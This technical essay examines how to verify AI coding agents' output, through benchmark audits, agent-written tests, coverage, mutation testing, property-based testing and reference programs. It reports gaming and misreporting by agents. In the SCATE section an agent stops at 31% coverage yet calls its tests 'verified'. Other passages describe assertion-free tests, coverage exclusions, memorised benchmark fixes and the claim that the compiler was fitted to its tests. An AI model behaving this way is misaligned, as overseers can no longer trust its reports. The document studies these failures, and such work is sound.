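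Four passing patches are too few to estimate a rate reliably. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know which patches were human-written.

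The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their judgments were strict or inconsistent. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR counted that as 50%. The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

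The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they failed to resolve the issue, broke other code, or were poorly written. Better tests could catch many of the functional failures. Krentsel and colleagues call this weakness in tests an evaluation gap, where a verifier fails to enforce a requirement on some input or condition it was supposed to cover. Example tests are much less useful for catching poor code quality, because they check a function's output, which can be the same whether the code is clean or verbose and hard to maintain.

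The figure of one half is probably out of date. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, whose main improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality. The agents also had only one attempt and no reviewer comments, whereas human contributors normally revise their work. METR expects better prompting to resolve many of the objections. A team running a coding loop would probably benefit from putting the project's standards in the prompt and checking as many as possible automatically, for instance with a formatter.

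### Tests that reject correct code

A test can also enforce a detail that the task never mentioned. OpenAI studied 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

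In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, read type hints. The tests imported a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report did not mention. A working solution that used another name failed with an import error before any test of its behaviour could run. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that was not in the task description. One task described a single bug in a function from SymPy, a mathematics library, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

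The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. The research group Epoch AI estimates 5% to 10%. METR's maintainers checked rejected patches for 27 issues and found valid ones for only 1, which seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's result. At least part of the difference arises because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. As models improve, they solve more of the sound tasks, so flawed tests account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

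If all 82 tasks were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not specify, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording for some tasks. Passing a narrow test may therefore show that a model has memorized the project's history, which is weak evidence of how it would do on new code.

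OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken too. Software engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents under human supervision identified 200. Many tests were too strict, but in 9.4% of the tasks the engineers said the main problem was tests that would accept an incomplete fix.

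OpenAI traces the overly strict tests to pull requests. Developers write these tests to check one specific change, after its function names and internal structure are settled. The same problem can arise in a coding loop if a team gives an agent tests from an earlier implementation but only a short description of the task. The request should state any name or format the tests rely on, or the tests should use only the interface the request describes.

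### Tests that the agent writes itself

Agents often write tests without being asked, but it is unclear how much this helps. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Without special instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 created new test files on 83.6% of tasks and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 created them on only 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%.

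They then changed the instructions for four models, telling two to write at least one new test file and the other two not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks with new test files before | Solved before (of 500) | Solved after (of 500) | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 2.4% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62.0% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
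| Kimi K2 Thinking | Do not write tests | 97.6% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Do not write tests | 88.4% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved tasks was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. For Kimi, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so writing fewer tests could have lowered its success rate. The agents could still run the project's existing tests and make quick checks on the command line, so the experiment measured only the value of new test files.

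Lin and colleagues went further and barred agents from running project code at all, which also had little effect. However, both experiments used SWE-bench tasks, and models may have memorized some of the fixes from their training data. Tests could matter more on code that was not in that data.

Many of the test files that agents write are only partly verifiers. Chen and colleagues found that they contain far more statements that print a value than assertions, which compare a value with a condition and fail if it does not hold. On the tasks it solved with new test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 of these print statements and 5 assertions. Printed values can help with diagnosis, but the model has to judge whether they are correct. For example, printing `largest([-2, -1])` displays the wrong answer, 0, without reporting a failure.

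A model that writes more tests does not necessarily write better ones. *SWE Atlas* (2026) asked models to write tests for specified behaviour, then checked whether the tests caught deliberately broken code. Stronger models wrote fewer tests but aimed them at specific weaknesses, and their tests caught more of the right failures.

When an agent writes its tests after the code, it may also take the expected answers from that code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model wrote ten solutions to each task in three sets of Python problems. The researchers kept only solutions that ran but gave wrong answers and failed no more than half of the reference tests. For each task, they chose the remaining solution whose fault was hardest to detect, then had models write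 tests for the task.

Tests the model wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote from the task description alone, before any code. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the difference. Both rates are low partly because the faults were deliberately chosen to be hard. Even so, hiding the code from the model solves only part of the problem, because tests written without it still missed most of the faults.

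### Writing the tests first

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test, writes enough code to pass it, and then tidies the code. Writing the tests first could help a language model because it has to specify what the program should do on particular inputs before choosing an implementation, and because it cannot take the expected answers from faulty code that it has not yet written.

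Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TDD-Agent*, tested the approach at two scales. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, they compared a prompt that asked for tests before the solution with four that asked for reasoning or a plan. On RepoEval, a set of 455 functions missing from real Python projects, they compared TDD-Agent, a full test-first agent, with mini-SWE-agent, a simple general-purpose coding agent. They judged whether each function was correct using the projects' own tests, which TDD-Agent could not see.

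| Model | LiveCodeBench: best other prompt | LiveCodeBench: tests first | RepoEval: mini-SWE-agent | RepoEval: TDD-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 70.0% | 61.3% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.5% | 67.9% | 84.2% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 43.0% | 44.9% | 53.0% | 59.3% |

The prompt alone improved on the best alternative by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points. The full agent's advantage was 6 to 17 points, and it used 3% to 34% more input tokens. But the larger gain cannot be attributed to the order of writing alone, because the two agents also had different tools, and TDD-Agent ran tests and revised for up to ten rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first six or seven rounds.

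TDD-Agent is allowed to change its tests as well as its code. It can therefore correct a wrong expected answer that would otherwise force it to write wrong code, but it can also change a test to match a faulty program. In this experiment, the changes mostly seem to have helped. When the researchers ran each round's tests on the projects' original, correct functions, the share of test suites that passed generally rose from one round to the next. Later tests also ran more of the code and caught more of the deliberately introduced faults.

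DeepSeek often kept strengthening its tests after its code had passed them, and it gained more from further rounds than the other models did. Qwen sometimes stopped while its own tests were still failing. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of 87 papers and other records, likewise found that giving a model tests does not ensure that it follows them. The software around the agent can enforce the tests by preventing the agent from finishing while a required test fails.

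Giving the testing to a separate agent is another way to keep the code from influencing the tests. AgentCoder, a 2024 system that Yu and colleagues describe, uses separate programmer and tester agents, whereas TDD-Agent uses one agent that keeps the whole conversation. The comparison by Konstantinou and colleagues suggests that what the tester sees matters more than whether it has a separate role. A tester that reads faulty code before choosing its expected answers could lose much of the advantage, while even the same model could gain from a new conversation containing only the request. Under either arrangement, the code and the tests can still share the same misreading of the request, so a person still has to check the expected answers for the cases that matter most.

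## Coverage and mutation testing: checking the tests

People can check a test's expected answer by reading it, but they can easily overlook a case that no test includes. Coverage measurements and mutation testing help find such gaps.

### What coverage measures

Each of the usual coverage measures is a fraction:

- line coverage = executable lines that ran ÷ all executable lines
- branch coverage = branch outcomes that occurred ÷ all branch outcomes
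- condition coverage = combinations of condition values that occurred ÷ all possible combinations

Executable lines exclude comments and blank lines. A branch is a place where the program can continue in more than one way. An `if` can be true or false, and a loop can run its body again or end. Conditions are the true-or-false parts of a decision, and a decision with n conditions has up to 2^n combinations. Strict condition coverage requires tests to cover all of these combinations, though looser versions exist. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) calls the strict version modified condition coverage. The aviation standard DO-178B requires a similar measure for the most critical aircraft software.

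Branch coverage and condition coverage differ for the line `if text is None or text == "":`. Testing it with an empty string and with "abc" makes the decision true once and false once, so branch coverage is 100%. Condition coverage is only 2/3, because the text can be `None` (Python's missing value), empty or neither, and the tests cover only the last two cases. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo et al., 2026) gives a similar example in Java.

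A suite can score 100% on all three measures and still miss a fault. Here is the faulty `largest` again:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Suppose the only test expects 7 for [5, 3, 7]. All five lines of the body run, the loop both repeats and exits, and the `if` is true for 5 and 7 and false for 3. Line and branch coverage are therefore 100%, as is condition coverage, because the `if` has only one condition. But the function wrongly returns 0 for [-2, -1], because the fault depends on the numbers in the list, not on which lines run.

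Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. Tests can't find a fault in a line they never run, but a coverage tool counts every line they do run, whether or not they check the result. Even a failing test can add coverage. Shi and colleagues had four models write 14,320 test files for complex Java functions, and 623 of the files failed because an assertion contradicted the code. A coverage tool may still count the lines that ran before the assertion failed.

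### Whether higher coverage means better tests

Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random test suites from the developers' tests for five large Java programs and measured the share of planted faults each suite caught. Suites with higher statement coverage, which is nearly the same as line coverage, caught more. The rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that ranking the suites by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by the share of faults caught.

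Larger test suites run more code and catch more faults, so suite size accounts for part of the correlation between coverage and fault detection. Inozemtseva and Holmes found that among suites of equal size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. It fell from at least 0.80 to about zero for the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Branch and condition coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but that a fixed percentage makes a poor target.

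*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), a paper by other researchers at the same conference, disputed the comparison because developers rarely choose between several suites for one program. They have one suite and want to know how good it is. Across a large set of open-source projects, statement coverage was the best predictor of how many planted faults a suite caught.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argued in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that holding suite size fixed is itself misleading. Developers write tests to exercise more of the program's behaviour, and the suite grows as a result, not because they are aiming for a certain number of tests. In a simulation with 231 real faults, choosing tests that added coverage found the faults more often than choosing the same number at random. Once the chosen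 tests covered everything they could, coverage gave no further guidance. The best strategy was to choose tests by coverage first and then by planted faults. These results are compatible with the 2014 advice, since coverage can help developers choose the next test without showing that the finished suite is good.

For tests written by language models, how well coverage predicts bug detection depends on the code the model reads. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines 101,123 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, models with higher average branch coverage also detected more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model settings. Among suites by the same model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. When the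 models wrote tests from the buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to bug detection in every comparison.

A major reason is that models copy wrong answers from the faulty code they read, the effect that Konstantinou and colleagues measured. For example, one buggy method reported "abc" as different from the same letters stored as another Java type, and a model wrote a test that required that wrong answer. The test ran the faulty code, so it still counted towards coverage.

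In a coding loop, one model often writes all the tests, and the new code may be wrong. Under these conditions, a rise in coverage from 70% to 90% is weak evidence that the tests would reveal a bug in that code.

Coverage is still worth measuring in a loop because tests never run many of the changes that agents make. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python, and they ran none of the changed lines in 64.8% of the Python pull requests. Agents often added their own tests, but these raised coverage in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python pull requests that contained both code and tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found no significant difference between agent-supported and human pull requests in how much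 of the changed code the tests covered.

### Generating tests from a coverage report

A coverage report lists exactly which lines did not run, so a program can use it to request tests:

1. Run the existing tests and list the lines and branches that did not run.
2. Give a model the relevant code and ask for a test that reaches them.
3. Run the new test several times.
4. Keep the test if it passes every time and adds coverage. Otherwise discard it, or send the error back to the model.

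Meta's TestGen-LLM was an early industrial tool for improving unit tests with an LLM. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) reports that it kept a generated test only if the test built, passed five times out of five and ran at least one line that no existing test ran. In a trial on Instagram code, it generated at least one test that built for 75% of the test classes, one that also passed reliably for 57%, and one that also added coverage for 25%. In later use it improved about 10% of 1,979 test classes, and engineers accepted 73% of its proposals. Most gains were small. In one trial the median test added 2.5 lines of coverage, although one test added 1,326.

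These filters would never accept the test that `largest` needs. Suppose the project already tests [5, 3, 7], and a model proposes a test that expects -1 for [-2, -1]. The new test fails on the faulty function, so the second filter discards it. If someone later corrects the function, the test passes but adds no coverage, so the third filter discards it. Alshahwan and colleagues knew that a failing test might have found a real fault, but their system could not automatically tell a real fault from a wrong expected answer. They judged the wrong answer more likely, so the system discards failing tests and keeps only regression tests.

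*CoverUp* (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2024) prompts a model to write tests for specific lines that did not run. It labels those lines in the code and lets the model look up other definitions. If a new test fails or adds no coverage, CoverUp continues the conversation with the error message instead of discarding the test. Nearly 40% of the successful tests came from these continued conversations. With GPT-4o, CoverUp reached a median of 80% combined line and branch coverage per module on difficult Python code, compared with 47% for CodaMosa, an earlier tool that combined random search with a language model.

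Current coding agents can run this cycle themselves, but they may stop early. In *SCATE*, Gu, Nashid and Mesbah (2026) asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to maximise the coverage of one Java class. The agent stopped at 31% branch coverage and reported that the tests were "generated and verified". SCATE is a supervisor that decides after each round whether to repeat the request, give the agent a tool that analyses the paths not yet run, or stop. It learns to make these decisions from the coverage gained and the money spent. The table gives averages for 80 complex classes, with Gemini CLI running a small, cheap model.

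| Method | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Planted faults caught | Cost per class | Minutes per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, one round | 50.5% | 43.8% | Not reported | $0.08 | 1.5 |
| Agent, eight rounds | 77.3% | 70.2% | 59.6% | $0.80 | 16.5 |
| Agent with SCATE | 82.8% | 74.7% | 64.7% | $0.69 | 15.1 |

Most of the improvement came from making the agent keep working. Line coverage with SCATE was 32 points higher than after a single round, but only 5.5 points higher than after eight unsupervised rounds. With Claude Code and Claude Haiku 4.5, SCATE raised line coverage by only 6 points over the unsupervised agent, probably because that agent left less undone. Tests from the supervised Gemini runs still missed about a third of the planted faults, although some of those may have been harmless changes.

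### Tests that run code without checking it

An agent whose only target is coverage has no reason to check any results. This test is enough for 100% line and branch coverage of `largest`:

```python
def test_largest():
    largest([5, 3, 7])
```

The test contains no assertion, so it passes unless `largest` crashes. It would pass even if `largest` returned 0 for every list. Many coverage tools also let programmers exclude a line with a comment, so an agent could raise the coverage percentage without writing a test.

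Models have produced such tests by accident. Two of TestGen-LLM's proposals passed all three filters but contained no assertion. In one, the model left a "TODO" comment where the assertion belonged. Engineers rejected both during review, a step an unattended loop lacks. CoverUp's prompt asks for assertions, but the tool accepts any test that passes and adds coverage.

Requiring every test to contain an assertion would not be enough. Shi and colleagues found that Panta, another test generator, returned a placeholder in 1,073 of 3,580 runs. The placeholder's only assertion was `assertTrue(true)`, which cannot fail. Less obviously, a test may check only that a result exists or has the right type. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) classed 14.63% of the assertions in agents' tests as weak in this sense, a higher share than in human-written tests.

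Shi and colleagues tested what the assertions checked by altering the functions' results and counting how often an assertion failed. The tests detected 90% of the changes to true-or-false results, 71% of the changes to lists and other collections, and 63% of the changes to the type of error that a function raised. When the researchers replaced the contents of a returned object with default values, the tests detected the change in 53 of 163 cases. Models usually write tests that check simple results well, but their tests often check only that a complicated result exists.

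### How mutation testing works

Mutation testing applies the same idea to the whole program. A tool makes a copy of the program with one small change, such as a different operator or constant, and runs the tests on it. The altered copy is a mutant. If a test fails, the suite has caught the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could catch them, and the score leaves them out:

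mutation score = mutants caught ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Four mutants of the faulty `largest` give these results with the single test that expects 7 for [5, 3, 7]:

| Change | Result for [5, 3, 7] | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `n > best` becomes `n < best` | 0 | Caught |
| `best = n` becomes `best = n + 1` | 8 | Caught |
| `best = 0` becomes `best = 1` | 7 | Survives |
| `n > best` becomes `n >= best` | 7 | Equivalent |

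The last change matters only when `n` equals `best`, and then it just replaces a number with an equal one. No test can catch it, so it is left out of the mutation score, which is 2/(4 − 1), or 67%. The test without an assertion has the same coverage but would catch none of the mutants and score 0%.

The survival of the mutant that starts from 1 shows that no test depends on the starting value, which is where the bug is. But an agent could catch this mutant without finding the bug, by adding a test that expects 0 for [0]. The faulty function passes that test, and the mutant fails it by returning 1. The mutation score rises to 100%, but `largest` still gives the wrong answer for [-2, -1].

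A test with negative numbers and the correct expected answer would reveal the bug, but it would fail on the original function. Mutation testing needs tests that pass on the original, because if a test already fails there, its failure on a mutant doesn't show that it detected the change. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not use mutation testing for tests that models wrote from buggy code. An agent that finds a surviving mutant should take the expected answer from the requirement.

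The position of a surviving mutant also helps in repairing the test suite. If no test runs the altered line, the suite needs one that does. Otherwise it needs a better assertion or a different input, as in the `largest` example.

### How well mutation scores predict real bugs

Researchers have disagreed about how well planted faults stand in for real ones. In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues found that among suites of the same size, mutation score had little correlation with the detection of real faults. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues attribute much of this to the study's method. In one case, 42% of the available tests could detect the fault, so practically every random suite did. With no variation in detection, the correlation was zero regardless of the mutants.

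In their own experiment, they removed tests from sets that detected a real fault, keeping either the mutation score or only the coverage unchanged. Most sets that kept their mutation score still detected the fault, while those that kept only their coverage often did not. For tests written by language models, Zhao and colleagues again found a strong correlation (0.86) when comparing different models and a weak one among suites from the same model.

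Scores also depend on which changes the tool makes and what it counts as detecting one. Shi and colleagues compared PIT, a standard mutation tool for Java, with their own stricter method. For `if` statements, PIT's score was 0.93 and theirs was 0.45. Their method gave full credit only when the tests detected both forcing the condition to be true and forcing it to be false, which probably explains much of the gap. When they emptied error-handling blocks, the tests detected the change only 10% of the time.

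The same study found that models rarely try the kind of input that breaks `largest`. Where a function took a number, the tests included a negative one in only 23.8% of cases, though the true figure could be higher because the analysis could not determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments. When GPT-5.4 planned its tests before writing them, it covered 43% of the negative cases, and one round of feedback from surviving mutants raised this to 62%. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the share rose from 33% to 42%.

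### Generating tests from mutants

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) describes ACH, a successor to TestGen-LLM that Meta used to guard against privacy bugs. ACH starts from faults instead of unexecuted lines. It gives a model a description of an earlier privacy fault and prompts it to introduce a similar one into a class, producing a mutant. If the existing tests miss the new fault, ACH uses a second prompt to check whether the mutant behaves differently from the original class, and a third to generate a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

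ACH examined 10,795 classes and produced 9,095 mutants that built and passed the existing tests. It classified 4,660 of these mutants as real changes in behaviour and generated 571 tests from them. A line-coverage filter would have discarded 277 of the tests, nearly half, because they covered no new lines. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and considered 36% relevant to privacy.

Equivalent mutants, which behave identically to the original code, are a long-standing difficulty because no program can recognise all of them. ACH's model found 47% of them on its own and 96% after simple automatic preprocessing. Missing one wastes some computing but does not produce a bad test, because no test can pass on the original and fail on an equivalent mutant.

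Like TestGen-LLM, ACH discards any test that fails on the code under review, so it keeps no test that would expose a fault already in that code. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) uses these discarded tests. If a test passes on the old version but fails on a proposed change, the change has altered the program's behaviour, and someone can decide whether that was intended. If an agent's edit had introduced the fault in `largest`, a test expecting -1 for [-2, -1] would pass before the edit and fail after it. A coding loop can make the same comparison by running new tests on the code before and after each edit.

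Researchers are also using models to write mutants that are harder to catch. Traditional tools apply fixed rules, such as swapping one operator for another. According to *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026), these rules often fail to represent the variety of real faults. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), models were given a correct solution and its existing tests, and asked to write a faulty version that would pass them. Researchers then ran the versions that passed on the larger EvalPlus test suites to check whether they were really wrong.

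### The computing cost

Measuring coverage requires running the tests once. According to Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, the common Python tool coverage.py can add up to 260% to the running time, while their own tool, SlipCover, adds almost nothing.

Mutation testing can require running the test suite once for every mutant. In the study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, PIT made between 9,552 and 50,302 mutants per program. For Closure, a JavaScript compiler with 30,779 mutants, a one-minute test suite would take 21 days to run on all of them. Running only the tests that reach the altered line, and stopping at the first failure, reduces this time considerably. ACH reduces it further by making only a few mutants for one specific concern.

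In a coding loop, the approach that takes the least compute is to measure coverage first and then mutate only the lines that the agent changed and the tests ran. Google uses a similar combination of coverage and mutation, according to Chen, Gopinath and colleagues. If an edit changes 20 lines and a tool makes three mutants per line, there are 60 mutants to test. At two seconds per run of the relevant tests, the check takes two minutes. That is too slow to repeat after every small edit but practical before accepting a finished change.

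## Generated inputs, stated properties and reference programs

A surviving mutant shows that the tests have a gap, but someone still has to think of an input that fills it and work out the correct output. A program can generate thousands of inputs in seconds, too many for a person to work out the correct output for each. The verifier can instead check each result against a general rule, watch for crashes, or compare the result with that of another program or another run.

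### Stating a property

A property is a rule that a program must obey on every valid input. For `largest`, the result must be in the list, and no number in the list may exceed it. In Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, the test looks like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
def test_largest(numbers):
    result = largest(numbers)
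    assert result in numbers
    assert all(n <= result for n in numbers)
```

The `@given` line describes the legal inputs, which here are non-empty lists of integers. Hypothesis draws 100 of them by default and runs the test on each. If it draws [-310, -7, -52], the faulty function returns 0, which is not in the list, so the first assertion fails. Hypothesis then shrinks the input, removing irrelevant detail by trying shorter lists and numbers closer to zero and keeping each change that still makes the test fail. It ends at [-1], because the function gives the right answer for [0], and the agent gets [-1] as the failing input.

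Neither assertion is enough alone. A function that always returned the first element would pass the first assertion, and the faulty function passes the second on every list because its result is never below any element. Together the assertions allow only one answer, but many properties are less complete. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that checks only whether a sorted list is in order, which a sorting function that drops elements would pass. Formal specifications can be incomplete in the same way.

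Some useful properties describe a round trip. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an Amazon cloud library function that splits a dictionary into chunks. Joining the chunks should give back the original dictionary. The test failed because the function kept returning the first chunk.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, changes them at random, for instance by flipping bits or deleting pieces, and runs the program on the results. Many fuzzers keep an altered input if it reaches code that no earlier input reached, and then alter it again. The usual oracle is that the program should not crash.

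Some serious faults cause no crash. A C program can write one byte past the end of an array and keep running with corrupted data. Memory checkers such as AddressSanitizer add a test to each memory access and stop the program at the first illegal access, which gives the fuzzer a crash to detect.

Fuzzing for crashes would not find the fault in `largest`, because the faulty version never crashes on a list of numbers. If the fuzzer also tried the empty list, it would flag the corrected function instead of the faulty one, because only the corrected function stops with an error.

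Fuzzing a library requires a harness, a short program that turns the fuzzer's raw data into calls to the library's functions. Models can write these too. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) describes HarnessAgent, whose harnesses exposed memory errors in several projects, including exiv2, lcms and libssh. Developers have fixed most of these errors. Some other crashes were false alarms, because the harness had broken one of the library's internal rules, such as which code must free a piece of memory. HarnessAgent wrote better harnesses than earlier methods but used more time and tokens. A harness can also be the starting point for a proof, as in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

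### Comparing two programs or two runs

Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that should agree. Python's built-in `max` can be the reference for `largest`. On [-1], `max` returns -1 and the faulty function returns 0.

If no reference exists, a programmer can often write a slow but simple one. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) calls comparison with a known right answer by far the most important technique for testing algorithms. The post is about a bug in Rust's regular-expression library, where a search that should have matched the whole text "zabb" returned only "b". Another programmer's fuzzer had missed the bug because it had no oracle, and a wrong match does not cause a crash. matklad wrote a new fuzzer that found a different bug in the same version and then the original one. But matklad knew what to look for, so the case is weak evidence of how well the method finds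 unknown faults.

Verifiers need this kind of testing too. *Who checks the model checkers?* (Konnov, 2026) describes a fuzzer that generates specifications in TLA+, a language for describing system designs. The fuzzer runs two established checking tools on each specification and compares their verdicts. It can also test the AI-written checkers that began to appear during 2026, or compare a single tool's verdicts under different settings, such as one worker and several.

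Metamorphic testing runs one program on related inputs and checks how the results relate. Adding 10 to every number in a list should add 10 to the largest. The faulty function returns 0 for [-1] and 9 for [9], so it fails this check. Reordering the list should not change the result, but checking this rule would never expose the fault, because the function gives the same wrong answer for every order.

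The method is useful when an input has no single right answer. A language model could answer a prompt in many acceptable ways, but the software serving it should not change the response because other users' requests arrive at the same time. An agent in Naziri and colleagues' study tested that property by comparing two runs.

### A C compiler with GCC as the reference

Carlini's C compiler project used a reference program inside a coding loop. For most of the project, the verifiers were compiler test suites and scripts that built open-source programs such as SQLite, Redis and Lua. Carlini added tests after noticing new kinds of mistakes. To save time, an agent could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs so that the agent could recognise its own regressions, and the agents' samples together covered every file.

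These suites were little help with the Linux kernel. When the compiled kernel failed, it was unclear which of its many source files the new compiler had translated wrongly. Carlini therefore used GCC, an established compiler, as a known-good reference. The harness compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files given to the new compiler. If it broke, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. With one bad file among 1,000, halving the number of suspect files each time would find it in about ten builds. Different agents could then work on different bugs. Some pairs of files failed only when the new compiler compiled both, and finding them took a further search.

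The project ran Claude Opus 4.6 for nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access. Their compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, large programs such as PostgreSQL and FFmpeg, and the game Doom. It had a 99% pass rate on most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests.

The new compiler also had clear failures. One early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors needs 16-bit code within a 32-kilobyte limit. The compiler's version was more than 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for that stage. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC with none, and some projects did not build at all. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini set up stricter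 automatic checks on each change, but attempts to remove the remaining limitations still often broke existing features.

The criticism that the agents had fitted the compiler to its tests came from Modular's review, written by Chris Lattner, who is known for the LLVM and Clang compiler projects. Willison (2026) notes in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was nevertheless generally impressed by the code. Carlini's list of failures gives the criticism some support, because the compiler produced inefficient programs, and a test that compares a program's output doesn't measure how efficiently it runs. However, an agent could hardly build the Linux kernel by memorising expected answers. But the kernel was one of the agents' targets, so building it is little evidence of how the compiler would handle code they had never tried. Carlini reports no held-out tests that would settle the matter, and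 warns that it is easy to see tests pass and wrongly assume the job is done.

### Properties written by a model

Few projects have a reference program like GCC to check their output against, but many have documentation from which a model can derive properties. Maaz and colleagues built an agent that reads Python code and its documentation, proposes properties, tests them with Hypothesis and decides whether each failure is a real bug. Using Claude Opus 4.1, the agent examined 933 modules from 100 packages and wrote 984 bug reports for $5,474, or $5.56 each.

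Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports. They often disagreed at first, but eventually judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be worth reporting to the maintainers. At that rate, each valid bug would cost about $9.93 to find. But the 50 reports came from the 80% that a model had scored highest. If the other 20% contained no valid bugs, the cost would rise to about $12.40. Under a stricter ranking, 18 of the 21 reports with the top score were valid.

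Naziri and colleagues later ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten harder programs, including PostgreSQL, OpenSSH, GCC and PyTorch. They compared it with Proptest-AI, which prompts a model with documentation but never runs the resulting tests. Each method covered 30 features per program.

| Method | Tests written | Model cost | Distinct failures | Real faults in a sample of 30 failures |
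|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that runs and revises its tests | 2,352 | $671 | 627 | 9 |
| Proptest-AI | 6,853 | $646 | 1,298 | 4 |

Scaling up from the samples gives about 190 real failures for the agent's tests and about 170 for Proptest-AI's, so the main difference is the number of false alarms someone has to sort through, though the samples are too small to be sure even of that. Both methods cost about $2.20 per feature. A much cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrote the agent's tests for $13 in total, but those tests reached less of the programs' code.

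The agent sometimes wrote its own reference program. To test cronie, a Unix program that runs jobs on a schedule, it read the manual, then wrote a generator of legal schedules and a 92-line Python model of the rules. It compared the model's run times with the times one of cronie's tools listed. For a job set to run every second day of the week from Sunday, the tool also listed midnight on Monday.

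In all, Naziri and colleagues ran the agent on 742 features and reported 180 bugs, including 30 from this comparison. Maintainers confirmed 109, rejected 3 and had not yet answered the other reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, which left 65 new ones. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The rest were wrong results, which a fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss.

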